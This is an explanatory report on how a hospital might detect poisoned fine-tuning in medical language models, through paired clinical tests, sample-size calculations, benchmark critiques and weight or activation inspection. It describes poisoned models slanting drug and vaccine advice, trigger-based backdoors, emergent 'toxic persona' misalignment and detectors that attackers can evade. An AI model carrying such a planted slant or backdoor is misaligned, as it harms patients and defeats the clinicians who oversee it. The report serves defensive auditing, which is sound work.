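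The order in which clinicians see information may also matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect appeared in both physicians and laypeople, and was particularly strong when physicians saw the model's explanation first. Poisoned models such as Yang and colleagues' supply such explanations with their advice.

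In a trial run, the hospital could ask clinicians to write down the treatment they would choose before opening the model's draft. A clinician who had chosen rest and paracetamol would then notice that the model had recommended naproxen, even if naproxen was also defensible. Across many patients, the hospital would have a record of how often the model and the clinicians disagreed, and which drug the model tended to recommend when they did.

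## Which clinical tests would catch the change, and how large must they be?

Clinicians who read drafts one at a time can miss a slant that would show up in a simple count of recommendations. Before deployment, the hospital gives the same unseen patient cases to the candidate model, the base model and, where possible, a clean twin. For each medical topic, it then compares how often each model recommends each drug, scan or vaccine. Yang and colleagues compared their models this way on 200 patients.

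### Building the test

The test cases should come from patients whose records were not used in the fine-tuning. The hospital removes the treatment each patient received from the record so that a model can't copy it. Every model then gets the same record, standing instruction and settings, and answers in free text, as it would in use. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which answer notes what each answer recommends.

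A word search is not enough for that last step, because "avoid naproxen" also contains the word naproxen. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) had a similar problem in *Misinformation Without Triggers* after training models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", since one answer could name both the true and the false capital. They used two human labellers, who agreed on 656 of 660 answers. Medical advice would probably cause more disagreement, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whether "consider an MRI scan if the pain persists" counts as ordering a scan.

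The test should ask for decisions as well as facts. Tian and Rizoiu had a simple program pick a country's capital from eight cities. The program relied only on a model's yes-or-no answers to questions about groups of four cities. In one experiment, a small poisoned model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests, but the false statements appeared to affect the program's choices even for those capitals. With the poisoned model, 26 choices that had been correct with a clean model changed to the planted false answer. Only about three choices differed in this way between two clean models. A medical model might likewise state correctly that naproxen can harm the kidneys and still recommend it to a patient with kidney disease.

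The hospital should also count errors other than the one it expects. In the same game, training on false data lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, by 26.4 percentage points, but the planted answer accounted for only 10.3 of those points. In the other new errors, the model named different wrong cities.

### Why the base model is not enough

A hospital that compared the candidate only with the base model could reject a clean model. GPT-4o ordered more MRIs after Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on clean data. In a test with 200 patients, chance alone would produce a rise that large only about once in 1,000 tests.

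Tian and Rizoiu found the same problem with exam scores. They trained an open model with 9 billion weights on documents containing false statements about the spleen. Its score on the broad exam MMLU was 8.0 points lower than the base model's but only 0.2 points lower than that of a model trained on matching true statements. Splitting the scores by subject did not solve the problem. Anatomy accuracy fell 15.6 points from the base model's level after the spleen training, but it also fell 10.4 points after training on false statements about capital cities. They used continued pre-training, and most of their false statements were not medical, but a hospital's fine-tuning could cause similar forgetting.

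Two models trained the same way on clean data will still disagree on some patients, because training involves chance. Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained two clean models, A and B, and compared both with the poisoned model P. If T(A, P) is the share of cases where A makes the right choice and P makes the planted wrong one, the excess due to poisoning is T(A, P) − ½[T(A, B) + T(B, A)]. The subtracted term is the average rate of the same change between the two clean models, measured in both directions.

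### Using the same patients for every model

Patients vary greatly in how much they need a scan. If each model saw different patients, one model might order more scans only because its patients were sicker. Giving both models the same patients removes that difference, and the hospital can then concentrate on the cases where the models disagree. Suppose it gives 1,000 cases to the candidate and a clean twin:

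| | Twin orders a scan | Twin orders no scan |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate orders a scan | 450 | 100 |
| Candidate orders no scan | 50 | 400 |

The candidate orders 550 scans and the twin 500. They agree on 850 cases, which don't help show which model orders more. Of the other 150, the candidate alone orders a scan in 100 and the twin alone in 50. McNemar's test uses only these 150 cases and computes (100 − 50)² / (100 + 50), which is 16.7. Chance alone would produce a value at least that high about once in 20,000 tests. If the hospital ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples, chance alone would produce a difference of at least five points about once in 40 tests.

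Tian and Rizoiu's exam results show a similar gain from pairing. Their paired comparison after training on false capitals gave a 95 per cent confidence interval about 1.1 points wide. If both models scored around 75 per cent, an unpaired comparison would have given one about 2.0 points wide.

### Changing one detail at a time

A hospital can learn more from each case by also testing a copy with one detail changed. Suppose the test includes 100 patients with back pain and healthy kidneys, and the hospital copies each record, changing only the kidney results to show kidney disease. If the twin recommends naproxen for 10 of the original patients and 1 of the copies, while the candidate recommends it for 30 and 25, the candidate recommends the drug too often and adjusts too little for kidney disease, which is a reason to avoid it.

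The hospital can also change a detail that should not affect the model's answer. Yang, Jin and colleagues did this in MedGuard, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about medical safety (*Ensuring Safety and Trust*, 2024). They changed only a patient's sex, race or ethnicity and checked whether the model's prediction of the risk of death or the cost of care stayed the same.

Ordinary models often fail such tests. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026), the University of Virginia's account of the published MedGuard study, gives an average score of 0.11 for consistency across races, where 1 would be perfect. Some of that inconsistency may come from the order of the answer options rather than from race. The preprint describes shuffling the options to stop models from scoring well by always choosing the same letter, and a model that favours certain positions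 could change its answer because of the shuffling alone.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used tests that adapt to a model instead of a fixed list. Cues meant to provoke biased reasoning changed the recommendations in 81 per cent of its fairness tests. As with reworded requests, a changed answer is therefore evidence of poisoning only if a clean twin changes its answers less often.

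### Keeping the cases private

If the supplier of the candidate model has the test cases, it can include them in the training data, deliberately or by accident. Good results would then be weak evidence of how the model performs on new patients. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on standard medical benchmarks could regenerate answer options that the researchers had removed from the questions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of medical benchmarks, describes widespread failure to address this contamination.

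Discharge notes from MIMIC-III suited Yang and colleagues' research but would be a poor choice for a hospital's acceptance test, because other developers can obtain them. The hospital's own recent records are better, provided it runs the models on its own machines. It also has to be careful what it tells a supplier after a failed test. If it shares the failed cases and later reuses them, the supplier can correct those answers without correcting the model's general behaviour.

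### How many cases?

The usual calculation allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and asks for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. For rates p₁ and p₂ in two separate groups, the number of cases needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 and 80 per cent, respectively. A hospital that makes many comparisons needs a stricter limit, because 100 comparisons at the 5 per cent level would produce about five false alarms even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, so with 100 comparisons the limit for each is 0.05 per cent, and 3.48 replaces 1.96 in the formula.

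| Change to detect | Cases per model, one comparison | Cases per model, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine recommendations fall from 99.5 to 20.4% | A dozen or so | A dozen or so |
| Naproxen recommendations rise from 4 to 12% | 177 | 420 |
| Fever accuracy falls from 79.8 to 71.6% | 425 | 1,010 |
| Scan orders rise from 50 to 55% | 1,560 | 3,720 |

The first row shows the difference between Yang and colleagues' clean and poisoned GPT-4o. In 12 cases, the clean model would recommend the vaccine to nearly every patient, and the poisoned model would recommend it to two or three. The formula is unreliable for samples this small, but about a dozen cases are also enough with an exact test.

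Detecting the naproxen slant also takes fairly few test cases. Yang and colleagues did not calculate a sample size in advance, but their 200 test patients would have been enough. The slant is an eight-point rise, which is easier to detect because naproxen starts from a low rate. Detecting the same rise from 50 per cent would take about 600 cases per model.

The fever row uses the result from Xie and colleagues' poisoned model. Their test had 183 fever questions, not the 425 needed, and would detect the change only about 45 per cent of the time if the true change were as large as the one they measured. A hospital would need about 8,000 questions to include 425 on fever if, as in their exam, one question in 19 concerned fever. The poisoned model's fall is slightly smaller when measured against the clean model trained on brief rationales, which scored 79.2 per cent, and detecting it would take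 about 500 fever questions.

Testing both models on the same patients can considerably reduce the number of cases needed. For the five-point rise in scan orders, 470 cases would be enough if the two models disagreed on 15 per cent of patients, as in the table of 1,000 cases. The reduction depends on how often the models agree, which the hospital could estimate from a small trial. Asking a model about the same patient several times would give a better estimate for that patient, but would not be a substitute for testing more patients.

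Testing for an unexpected change requires a larger test, and how much larger depends on what changes. Every answer about a patient with back pain can show whether the model recommends naproxen, paracetamol or a scan, so a hospital can compare 100 treatments with the same 420 cases. But testing knowledge of 100 diseases requires separate questions for each. Detecting a fall as large as the one for fever in any of them would take about 1,000 questions per disease, or about 100,000 in total. For a rare disease, the hospital may not have enough patients to base that many questions on.

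Testing on more patients also does not reduce the differences between training runs. Tian and Rizoiu trained an open model three times on the same misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. They then gave each version 12 requests for summaries, opinions or public briefings. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 5 of the first version's 12 answers, 2 of the second's and 8 of the third's. A small difference between one candidate and one twin could therefore come from chance variation in training, even in a test with thousands of patients. Training several twins would show how much the naproxen rate varies among clean models.

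### When no harmful answers appear

A hospital might look for harmful answers and accept the candidate model if it finds none. If 1 per cent of the model's answers were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A clean result from 300 cases therefore does not rule out a 1 per cent rate, which would mean about 100 harmful letters if the hospital sent 10,000.

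Even a model that has not been poisoned may make severe errors in testing. According to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, researchers from Stanford and Harvard tested 31 models on 100 real primary-care consultation cases, and even the best made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases. If poisoning raised the share of cases with a severe error from 13 to 14 per cent, detecting the rise in the overall rate would take about 18,000 unpaired cases per model. If the hospital instead counted only one harmful combination, such as ibuprofen with warfarin, the ordinary errors would not hide the new ones.

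### Could existing evaluations do this job?

MedGuard reports results separately for ten aspects of safety, such as confidentiality and tolerance of spelling mistakes, with 100 questions for each. That is better than a single average, but it doesn't separate results by medical topic. The question sets are also small, so a score that started at 50 per cent would have to change by about 19 points for an unpaired test to have 80 per cent power to detect the change.

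One MedGuard aspect looks closer to the naproxen case because it tests whether a model resists a prompt to recommend one company's drugs. However, a model can pass by ignoring such prompts and still prefer a drug because of its training.

The University of Virginia's account covers 16 commonly used models, while *Ensuring Safety and Trust* used 11. The two specialised medical models in the preprint had the lowest average scores, 0.22 and 0.29, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. The preprint attributes this partly to fine-tuning, which can make a model forget earlier safety training. A poor MedGuard score after medical fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of poisoning.

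OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to ordinary use because it grades free-text answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes 5,000 realistic scenarios across 26 specialties, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists themes such as emergency referrals and context-seeking, where the model must ask for missing information. These themes are still much broader than the choice of a painkiller.

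The scoring makes a narrow bias hard to detect. Physicians write criteria for each conversation and assign each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for bad behaviour. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a conversation's score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, and the final score is the average over all conversations. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 conversations involve a choice of painkiller, and a bad choice loses 8 of a possible 40 points. If poisoning made the model choose badly in an additional 8 per cent of those conversations, its final score out of 100 would fall by less than 0.01 points, and it would not fall at all if no criterion mentioned the drug.

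A hospital could still use HealthBench as a source of cases. It could give the benchmark's conversations to the candidate and a clean twin and count the recommendations in their answers, ignoring the official score. It could do the same with *HealthBench Professional*, which uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, including consultations about patient care and writing documents. But *HealthBench Professional* is an open benchmark, so a supplier could have trained on it.

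Other recent tests divide their results more finely or come closer to a real consultation. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate free-text answers to 507 Kenyan cases in 12 categories of nursing competency. The roughly 42 cases per category are enough to detect a change of about 28 percentage points from a starting rate of 50 per cent. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) score models on 30 criteria for safety and effectiveness. Such criteria could reveal a general decline in safety, but they would reveal a slant only if it violated one of them often enough to affect the score.

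*KlinikeBench* (2026) makes the model question a virtual patient and decide which examinations are needed. If evaluators counted the scans a model ordered, the 333 tasks could reveal needless ones that exam questions would miss. The best models succeed on fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks, although their diagnostic accuracy reaches 90.7 per cent. Because ordinary models fail so often, a low success rate would not point to poisoning.

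Tests of dangerous requests are even less suitable. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes MedSafetyBench, which scores how models handle prompts such as a request for the opioid dose that would make a patient addicted. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, also measures whether a model refuses harmless questions too often. Yang and colleagues' poisoned model could do well on both tests, because it answers an ordinary question about vaccination politely but gives the wrong recommendation.

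The paper on cybersecurity adds that models trained on poisoned data perform similarly to clean models on benchmarks, and it calls for more extensive clinical evaluation. The poisoning experiments described earlier support that similarity for medical exams, but not for MedSafetyBench or HealthBench. The results given here for MedGuard, HealthBench, KlinikeBench and the Kenyan cases all come from ordinary models, so they don't show how often these tests would detect a poisoned one. A direct check would be to run each evaluation on Yang and colleagues' clean and poisoned models and see whether the scores differ as clearly as the models' vaccine recommendations do.

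## Can the change be seen in the model's weights or internal activity?

A clinical test reveals a change only if it includes enough patients with the relevant condition. Inspecting the model itself might avoid that problem, because the changed weights are in the file whichever questions a tester asks. The hospital needs access to the weights, so it can inspect a model it trained or downloaded, but not one it can use only through a company's online service.

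### Do poisoned adapters have larger weights?

Yang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.3 on 0, 50 and 100 per cent poisoned examples and compared their weights using the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value in a list of numbers. The norms tended to be larger in adapters trained on more poison. The difference was clearer in the B matrices than in the A matrices, possibly because B starts at zero, so everything in it comes from training, whereas A starts with random numbers.

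Yang and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that without a baseline it is hard to tell whether one model's weights are unusually large. The norm of the weights reflects how far training moved the model. Poisoned answers probably moved Llama-3.3 further because it would seldom have given them otherwise, but correct answers can be unfamiliar too. An adapter that learned the house style of a radiation oncology department might have larger weights than one that learned to recommend naproxen slightly too often. More passes through the same clean data would usually enlarge the weights as well.

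A clean twin would provide a baseline, but the poisoned model may differ from it only slightly. Yang and colleagues tried to weaken the poison by changing each weight x to x(1 − αe⁻ˣ), with α set to 0.004 for LoRA matrix A and 0.008 for matrix B. This made the distribution of the poisoned adapter's weights similar to that of a normal adapter. LoRA weights are usually far smaller than 1, so e⁻ˣ is close to 1 and the formula shrinks the weights by only about 0.4 per cent in A and 0.8 per cent in B. If that was enough to remove the difference, a hospital would have to detect a change of less than 1 per cent. However, the formula may contain a misprint, because Yang and colleagues say it shrinks large values more than small ones, but for positive weights it does the opposite.

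The lowest nonzero contamination rate in this comparison was 50 per cent, ten times the invented hospital's rate. The paper also doesn't report how much the norms vary between repeated clean runs, which a hospital would need to know before setting a threshold.

### Comparing hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer while reading a text. It depends on the text as well as the weights, which stay the same whatever the model reads. A hospital can therefore use hidden states to look for changes in how the model processes medical questions in particular.

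Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, a preprint from June 2026, tested this on models fine-tuned on synthetic medical advice, some of it harmful. The method requires the base model, the candidate and 10 to 30 medical prompts, but nobody has to label any prompt or answer as harmful. It has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from a middle layer of the base model. This tool splits a hidden state into many features, few of them active at once and some of them interpretable. One feature might respond to bulleted lists, for example, and another to drug doses.
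2. Give each prompt x to both models and record their hidden states at its last token.
3. Subtract the base model's hidden state from the candidate's, which gives Δh(x).
4. Use the autoencoder to split this difference into features, set the ones associated with writing style to zero, and rebuild the difference from the rest.
5. Square the numbers in the rebuilt difference and add them up. Average this score over all the prompts and compare it with the average for a clean fine-tuned model.

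The score is S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh(x))))‖², where Enc splits the difference Δh(x) into features, mask removes the style features, and Dec rebuilds the difference from the remaining features.

Suppose fine-tuning added three units of a feature for page layout and four units of an unrelated feature for reckless advice. The score would be 3² + 4², or 25, without the filter and 16 with it, because the filter removes the layout feature. A clean model that had learned only the new layout would score 9 without the filter and 0 with it, so the filter should reduce false alarms from harmless changes in style.

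Parekh chooses which features to remove by exaggerating the difference between the two models and finding the features that this suppresses most. Most of these were very active in the base model, and Parekh links them to formatting, punctuation and tone. The features that became more active had been almost inactive.

The autoencoder may not suit this task, because it learned to rebuild hidden states, while CANARY applies it to the difference between two hidden states. It captured 74 to 88 per cent of the variation in hidden states, but Parekh gives no equivalent figure for the differences.

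The main results come from a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 at every contamination rate tested, from 1 to 20 per cent, while a comparison based on the models' written answers detected no contamination below 7.5 per cent. If these results hold for larger models, CANARY would easily detect the invented hospital's 5 per cent contamination.

### Do CANARY's claims hold up?

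The abstract reports that CANARY reached an AUROC of 1.000 at 1 per cent contamination across four model architectures, but the results support this only for the small Qwen model. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, reached about 0.82 at 5 per cent. For Gemma-2, with 2 billion weights, the only exact figure is 1.000 at 10 per cent, although Parekh counts it among three models that reached at least 0.95 at 5 per cent. All four models are smaller than any model in which Xie and colleagues managed to damage accuracy on fever.

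The AUROC also seems to compare scores for individual prompts, not one score per model. If every prompt produced a larger shift in the poisoned model than in the clean one, the AUROC would be 1.000, even if the gap was no larger than usual between two clean training runs. Parekh used several training runs but doesn't say how many. The stated false-positive rate of below 2.5 per cent follows from setting the alarm threshold two standard deviations above the clean average and assuming a bell-shaped distribution, not from counting false alarms across many clean models.

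Parekh also gives a formula for the lowest contamination rate the method can detect:

r* = Φ⁻¹(A) × σ√2 / c.

Here A is the tester's target AUROC, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and c is how much the average score rises per unit of contamination. Φ⁻¹ converts A to a value from the normal distribution, which is 1.645 for an AUROC of 0.95. For the small Qwen model, the paper reports a σ of 0.59, a c of about 25 and a detection limit of about 0.3 per cent. But with a target of 0.95, the formula gives 1.645 × 0.59 × 1.414 / 25 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent.

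The paper doesn't state its target AUROC, but these values give 0.3 per cent only if the target is about 0.54, barely better than guessing. Treating c as the rise per percentage point doesn't fix this, since the limit would then be 0.055 per cent. The paper puts SmolLM2's limit at 4.5 per cent, yet the model's AUROC was only about 0.82 at 5 per cent.

The formula assumes that the score rises in proportion to the contamination rate. The table compares the reported results with those calculated from the printed values of σ and c. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the poisoned and clean averages divided by the standard deviation.

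| Contamination rate (%) | Reported effect size | Predicted effect size | Reported AUROC | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 | 0.42 | 1.000 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 3.41 | 0.85 | 1.000 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 3.47 | 2.12 | 1.000 | 0.93 |
| 7.5 | 3.31 | 3.18 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 4.24 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 3.59 | 6.36 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 3.67 | 8.47 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The predicted effect grows twentyfold between 1 and 20 per cent poisoning, but the reported effect hardly changes. Perhaps a small amount of poisoned data is enough to cause the whole shift. Or the poisoned models may all have differed from the clean one in some other way, such as their data format or a training detail. CANARY would then be detecting that difference, and a harmless dataset that shared it could trigger a false alarm. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

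The claim that written answers reveal nothing below 7.5 per cent is also weaker than it sounds. Parekh used a technique that exaggerates the differences between the two models' word probabilities as the candidate writes, and counted a detection only if more than 5 per cent of the answers to 30 prompts were harmful, so one harmful answer was not enough. If the true rate of harmful answers was 3 per cent, a test of this size would miss it about 77 per cent of the time. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* reports that when the technique's inventors tested it on a different small model, trained on data with 5 per cent bad medical advice, about one answer in 30 was harmful, which would fall just short of Parekh's threshold.

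Another of Parekh's experiments is hard to reconcile with the claim. Suppressing 16 features in the small Qwen model at 5 per cent contamination lowered the share of harmful answers from 70 to 10 per cent. The prompts may have been chosen to provoke harm, but if they were a reasonable set of medical questions, a model that answered 70 per cent of them harmfully would not be hard to catch by reading its answers. In a separate task, identifying harmful prompts, CANARY's AUROC of 0.96 was no better than that of a simple comparison of the models' word probabilities. Parekh doesn't report how well that comparison detects poisoned models.

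Small, constrained updates to a model are also harder for CANARY to see, which matters because hospitals often train LoRA adapters.

To test for false alarms, Parekh fine-tuned the small Qwen model on text in the style of a legal adviser and, separately, on random tokens. Neither raised the score above the clean level, and the AUROC was about 0.5. This is evidence that CANARY does not react to every change. But the formula for S(x) does not measure harm, so only experiments can show whether CANARY ignores harmless changes, and a legal style is not the most difficult case. A better test, which Parekh did not report, would use a second legitimate medical model, such as one trained on cardiology letters when the clean reference was trained on oncology letters.

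### Signs of a bad persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found internal signs of bad training data in a much larger model. OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's hidden states. They gave the model the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's average activity changed. This method compares named features one by one, whereas CANARY combines everything that remains into a single number.

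The researchers tested whether 1,000 features that had become more active affected behaviour. They added each feature's direction to the hidden states of the original GPT-4o to see whether the model became misaligned, and subtracted it from those of the misaligned models to see whether they improved. Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was what they call the "toxic persona", which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in the autoencoder's reference texts. The researchers suggest that the model learned such characters from its original training data, and that fine-tuning on bad advice made it act like them more often.

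The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the health examples were subtly wrong. The model still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts at that rate, and mild misalignment appeared at 25 per cent. With insecure computer code, the feature also became more active at 5 per cent, but misalignment appeared only at 75 per cent. The experiment, which is independent of CANARY, supports the idea that hidden states can change before written answers do, at least on a test of general conduct. It doesn't show that the answers to medical questions were still sound at 5 per cent, because the misalignment score doesn't measure medical accuracy.

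Across the subjects tested, including health, the feature perfectly separated models fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code from those fine-tuned on correct examples. CANARY lacks this comparison with correct examples, but it was a fairly easy test. GPT-4o had written the correct answers itself, so training on them probably changed it less than training on a hospital's own letters would. In the same paper, GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 training steps on harmless text written by people. A legitimate fine-tune on clinicians' notes might therefore also raise the activity of some of these features.

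Checking for the toxic persona feature may also miss the changes that matter most here. When the researchers strengthened it, the model recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors. A candidate that had learned the wrong fever pattern for typhoid, or a preference for naproxen, might show no sign of a toxic persona. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate another of the ten features, which responds to understatement. That feature might be a better sign of bad medical advice, but the researchers didn't test it as a detector.

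The researchers describe their study as a relatively easy audit. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and compared the model before and after a short, narrow round of training. In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI says it expects this way of ranking features to find fewer that affect behaviour when fine-tuning is broader and teaches a model many things at once. A hospital's 20,000 letters would teach the candidate a format, a tone and many local habits, any of which could change more features than the poison did.

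### Good medical advice can raise the same features

A hospital can't repeat the GPT-4o experiment because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's weights. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly reproduced it on two models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The researchers fine-tuned both on the bad medical advice that Epifano later used.

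They averaged each model's hidden states at the last token before the answer begins, subtracted one average from the other, and called the result d. For each of 131,072 features, they then calculated the cosine similarity between d and the feature's direction v, which is d · v / (‖d‖‖v‖). The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. From the 200 features that had shifted most, they picked ten in each model that seemed relevant to misalignment, including ones for evil characters, psychological manipulation and sarcasm.

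Setting the ten features to zero made misaligned answers considerably less common without making the models incoherent, so the features seem to contribute to the behaviour. Some misalignment remained, which suggests other features are involved.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on good medical advice. In Llama, this strengthened the same ten features, though less than bad advice did. They call the size of the increase surprising and don't explain it. As with recommendation rates, a hospital that compared a sound Llama model only with its base model could therefore reject it.

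The researchers chose the ten features after seeing which ones had changed in the models trained on bad advice. To measure a detection rate and a false-positive rate, someone would have to fix the features in advance and test them on many new models, some clean and some poisoned.

### Reading the subject of the fine-tuning

Other methods try to describe what a model has learned instead of checking it for known signs of bad behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave base and fine-tuned models 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states at each of the first five tokens and converted these averages into lists of related words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

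The researchers also gave the word lists to an AI agent based on GPT-5, along with answers the model wrote when they added the average difference to its hidden states. The agent had to work out what the model had learned. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only question the models, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details. The study's 33 fine-tuned models included two trained on bad medical advice.

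A hospital could not judge whether the model's advice was good from even a perfect description of the fine-tuning data's subject. Legitimate medical fine-tuning should also leave medical traces, and the hospital already knows that it trained the model on discharge letters. The method would help more if it revealed something unexpected, such as "naproxen".

At a contamination rate of 5 per cent, the traces left by fine-tuning seem unlikely to reveal the naproxen recommendations. Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to ideas that all the fine-tuning examples share, and found that mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them. All of the invented hospital's examples concern patients going home, but only a small minority recommend naproxen, so the strongest words in the traces would probably be ones like "discharge" and "patient".

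Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several such methods on the same models. They planted five behaviours in versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights. They call all five backdoors, but two need no secret phrase and are close to trigger-free shifts. One model brings up whales when asked about classical music, and the other responds negatively about Elon Musk when asked about him.

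Their strongest method takes each matrix that writes a layer's results into the model's hidden state and subtracts the base model's weights from the candidate's. It splits the difference into independent directions and keeps the four strongest. It then estimates which words each direction would make more or less likely after the later layers have processed it, which gives a ranking of 72,558 words. A method does well if a word that names the planted behaviour ranks near the top.

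For the model that mentions whales, a relevant word ranked 4th in the weight comparison and 40th in the best version of the hidden-state comparison. For the model that criticises Musk, the ranks were 20th and 2,126th. The weights were more informative than the hidden states in these two cases, although the hidden-state comparison used texts unrelated to the behaviour. Neither family of methods was reliable against attackers who knew how it worked.

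For each behaviour, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control, effectively a clean twin, on the same prompts with normal answers. The words about whales and the criticisms of Musk did not rank highly in the controls, so the methods were not just picking up the training questions.

Another of their experiments shows how misleading a comparison can be without such a control. They used LoRA to train a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The weight comparison ranked a word associated with refusal first, which looked like a successful detection. But refusal words ranked just as highly for the control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request. Fine-tuning had changed how both models handled refusals, and none of the methods could tell the dangerous model from the safe one.

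The results are only weak evidence about how well the method would detect a small slant in a large medical dataset. Between 20 and 50 per cent of the training examples contained the planted behaviour, and Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that a large legitimate fine-tune could push it below the strongest directions. Their scoring also needs a word that names the behaviour. "Naproxen" would work for the slant, but no single word describes lower accuracy on fever.

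They also did not test a harmless model that had learned the same subject. They expect a model legitimately trained to talk about whales to rank whale words highly too. Similarly, a model trained on letters from a pain clinic might put "naproxen" near the top because the clinic's patients often need it.

### How many clean twins?

All these methods need a range of normal results, which one clean twin can't provide. Suppose the hospital trains several twins, calculates the same score for each, and flags the candidate if it scores higher than all of them. A clean candidate from the same kind of data and training is as likely as any twin to score highest, so with three twins it would be wrongly flagged one time in four. Reducing that false-positive rate to 5 per cent would take 19 twins, unless the hospital assumed a shape for the distribution of scores. University Hospital Erlangen needed 58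 hours to train its model. At that rate, training 19 twins one after another on the same hardware would take about 46 days.

The hospital also has to find clean data for the twins. If it reuses the candidate's records, it may train the poison into the twins too. Records from other years or departments avoid that risk but differ in patients, drugs and writing style, and these legitimate differences can also change the weights and hidden states. A hospital that downloads a finished model may have to compare it with other medical models built from the same base, whose developers probably chose different data and settings.

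## Can an auditor find the change without knowing where to look?

A hospital can count every drug that a model recommends to its test patients, but only for the complaints it thought to include. An auditor who doesn't know the target topic has to find it first. One approach compares the candidate with the base model on many tasks, and another has a language model with tools search for the topic. A third, called amplification, exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed. Of these, researchers have tried only amplification on models fine-tuned on medical advice, and those tests did not involve a slant towards one treatment.

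### Searching task by task

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a way to audit models in which a whole task, such as writing a verse, triggers the poisoned behaviour. The method requires answers and next-word probabilities from the candidate and the base model, but no weights or training data. The auditor starts with a list of possible tasks (141 in the paper's tests) and up to 30 prompts for each.

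The first stage finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most:

1. The base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens.
2. Both models read the prompt and this continuation. At each token, the auditor records the probabilities they give to the possible next tokens. Both models read the same text, so any difference comes from the fine-tuning.
3. The auditor measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m). Here p and q are the two models' probabilities, m is their average, and KL(p‖m) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all tokens. The result is zero if the models agree exactly.
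4. The auditor averages the result for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

In the second stage, the auditor looks for planted content in 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. Phrases of up to six words count if they include a word that appears neither in the prompt nor in any of the base model's answers. The auditor flags the candidate model if such a phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of its answers. For example, one poisoned model mentioned Guatemala in 87 per cent of its verses, and the base model never did.

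Sun and colleagues trained each poisoned model on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, so 1.0 to 4.8 per cent of the training examples were poisoned.

| Result | Llama-3.1 (8 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models tested | 108 | 108 |
| Target task among the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Planted content found when the auditor knows the task | 64 | 68 |
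| Full audit names the right task | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The full audit succeeded for 52 per cent of the poisoned Llama models and 56 per cent of the poisoned Qwen models. It wrongly flagged one of the 30 clean models in the main set and one or two of 48 other clean models, depending on the random draw of answers. When Sun and colleagues skipped the shortlist and ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, they wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

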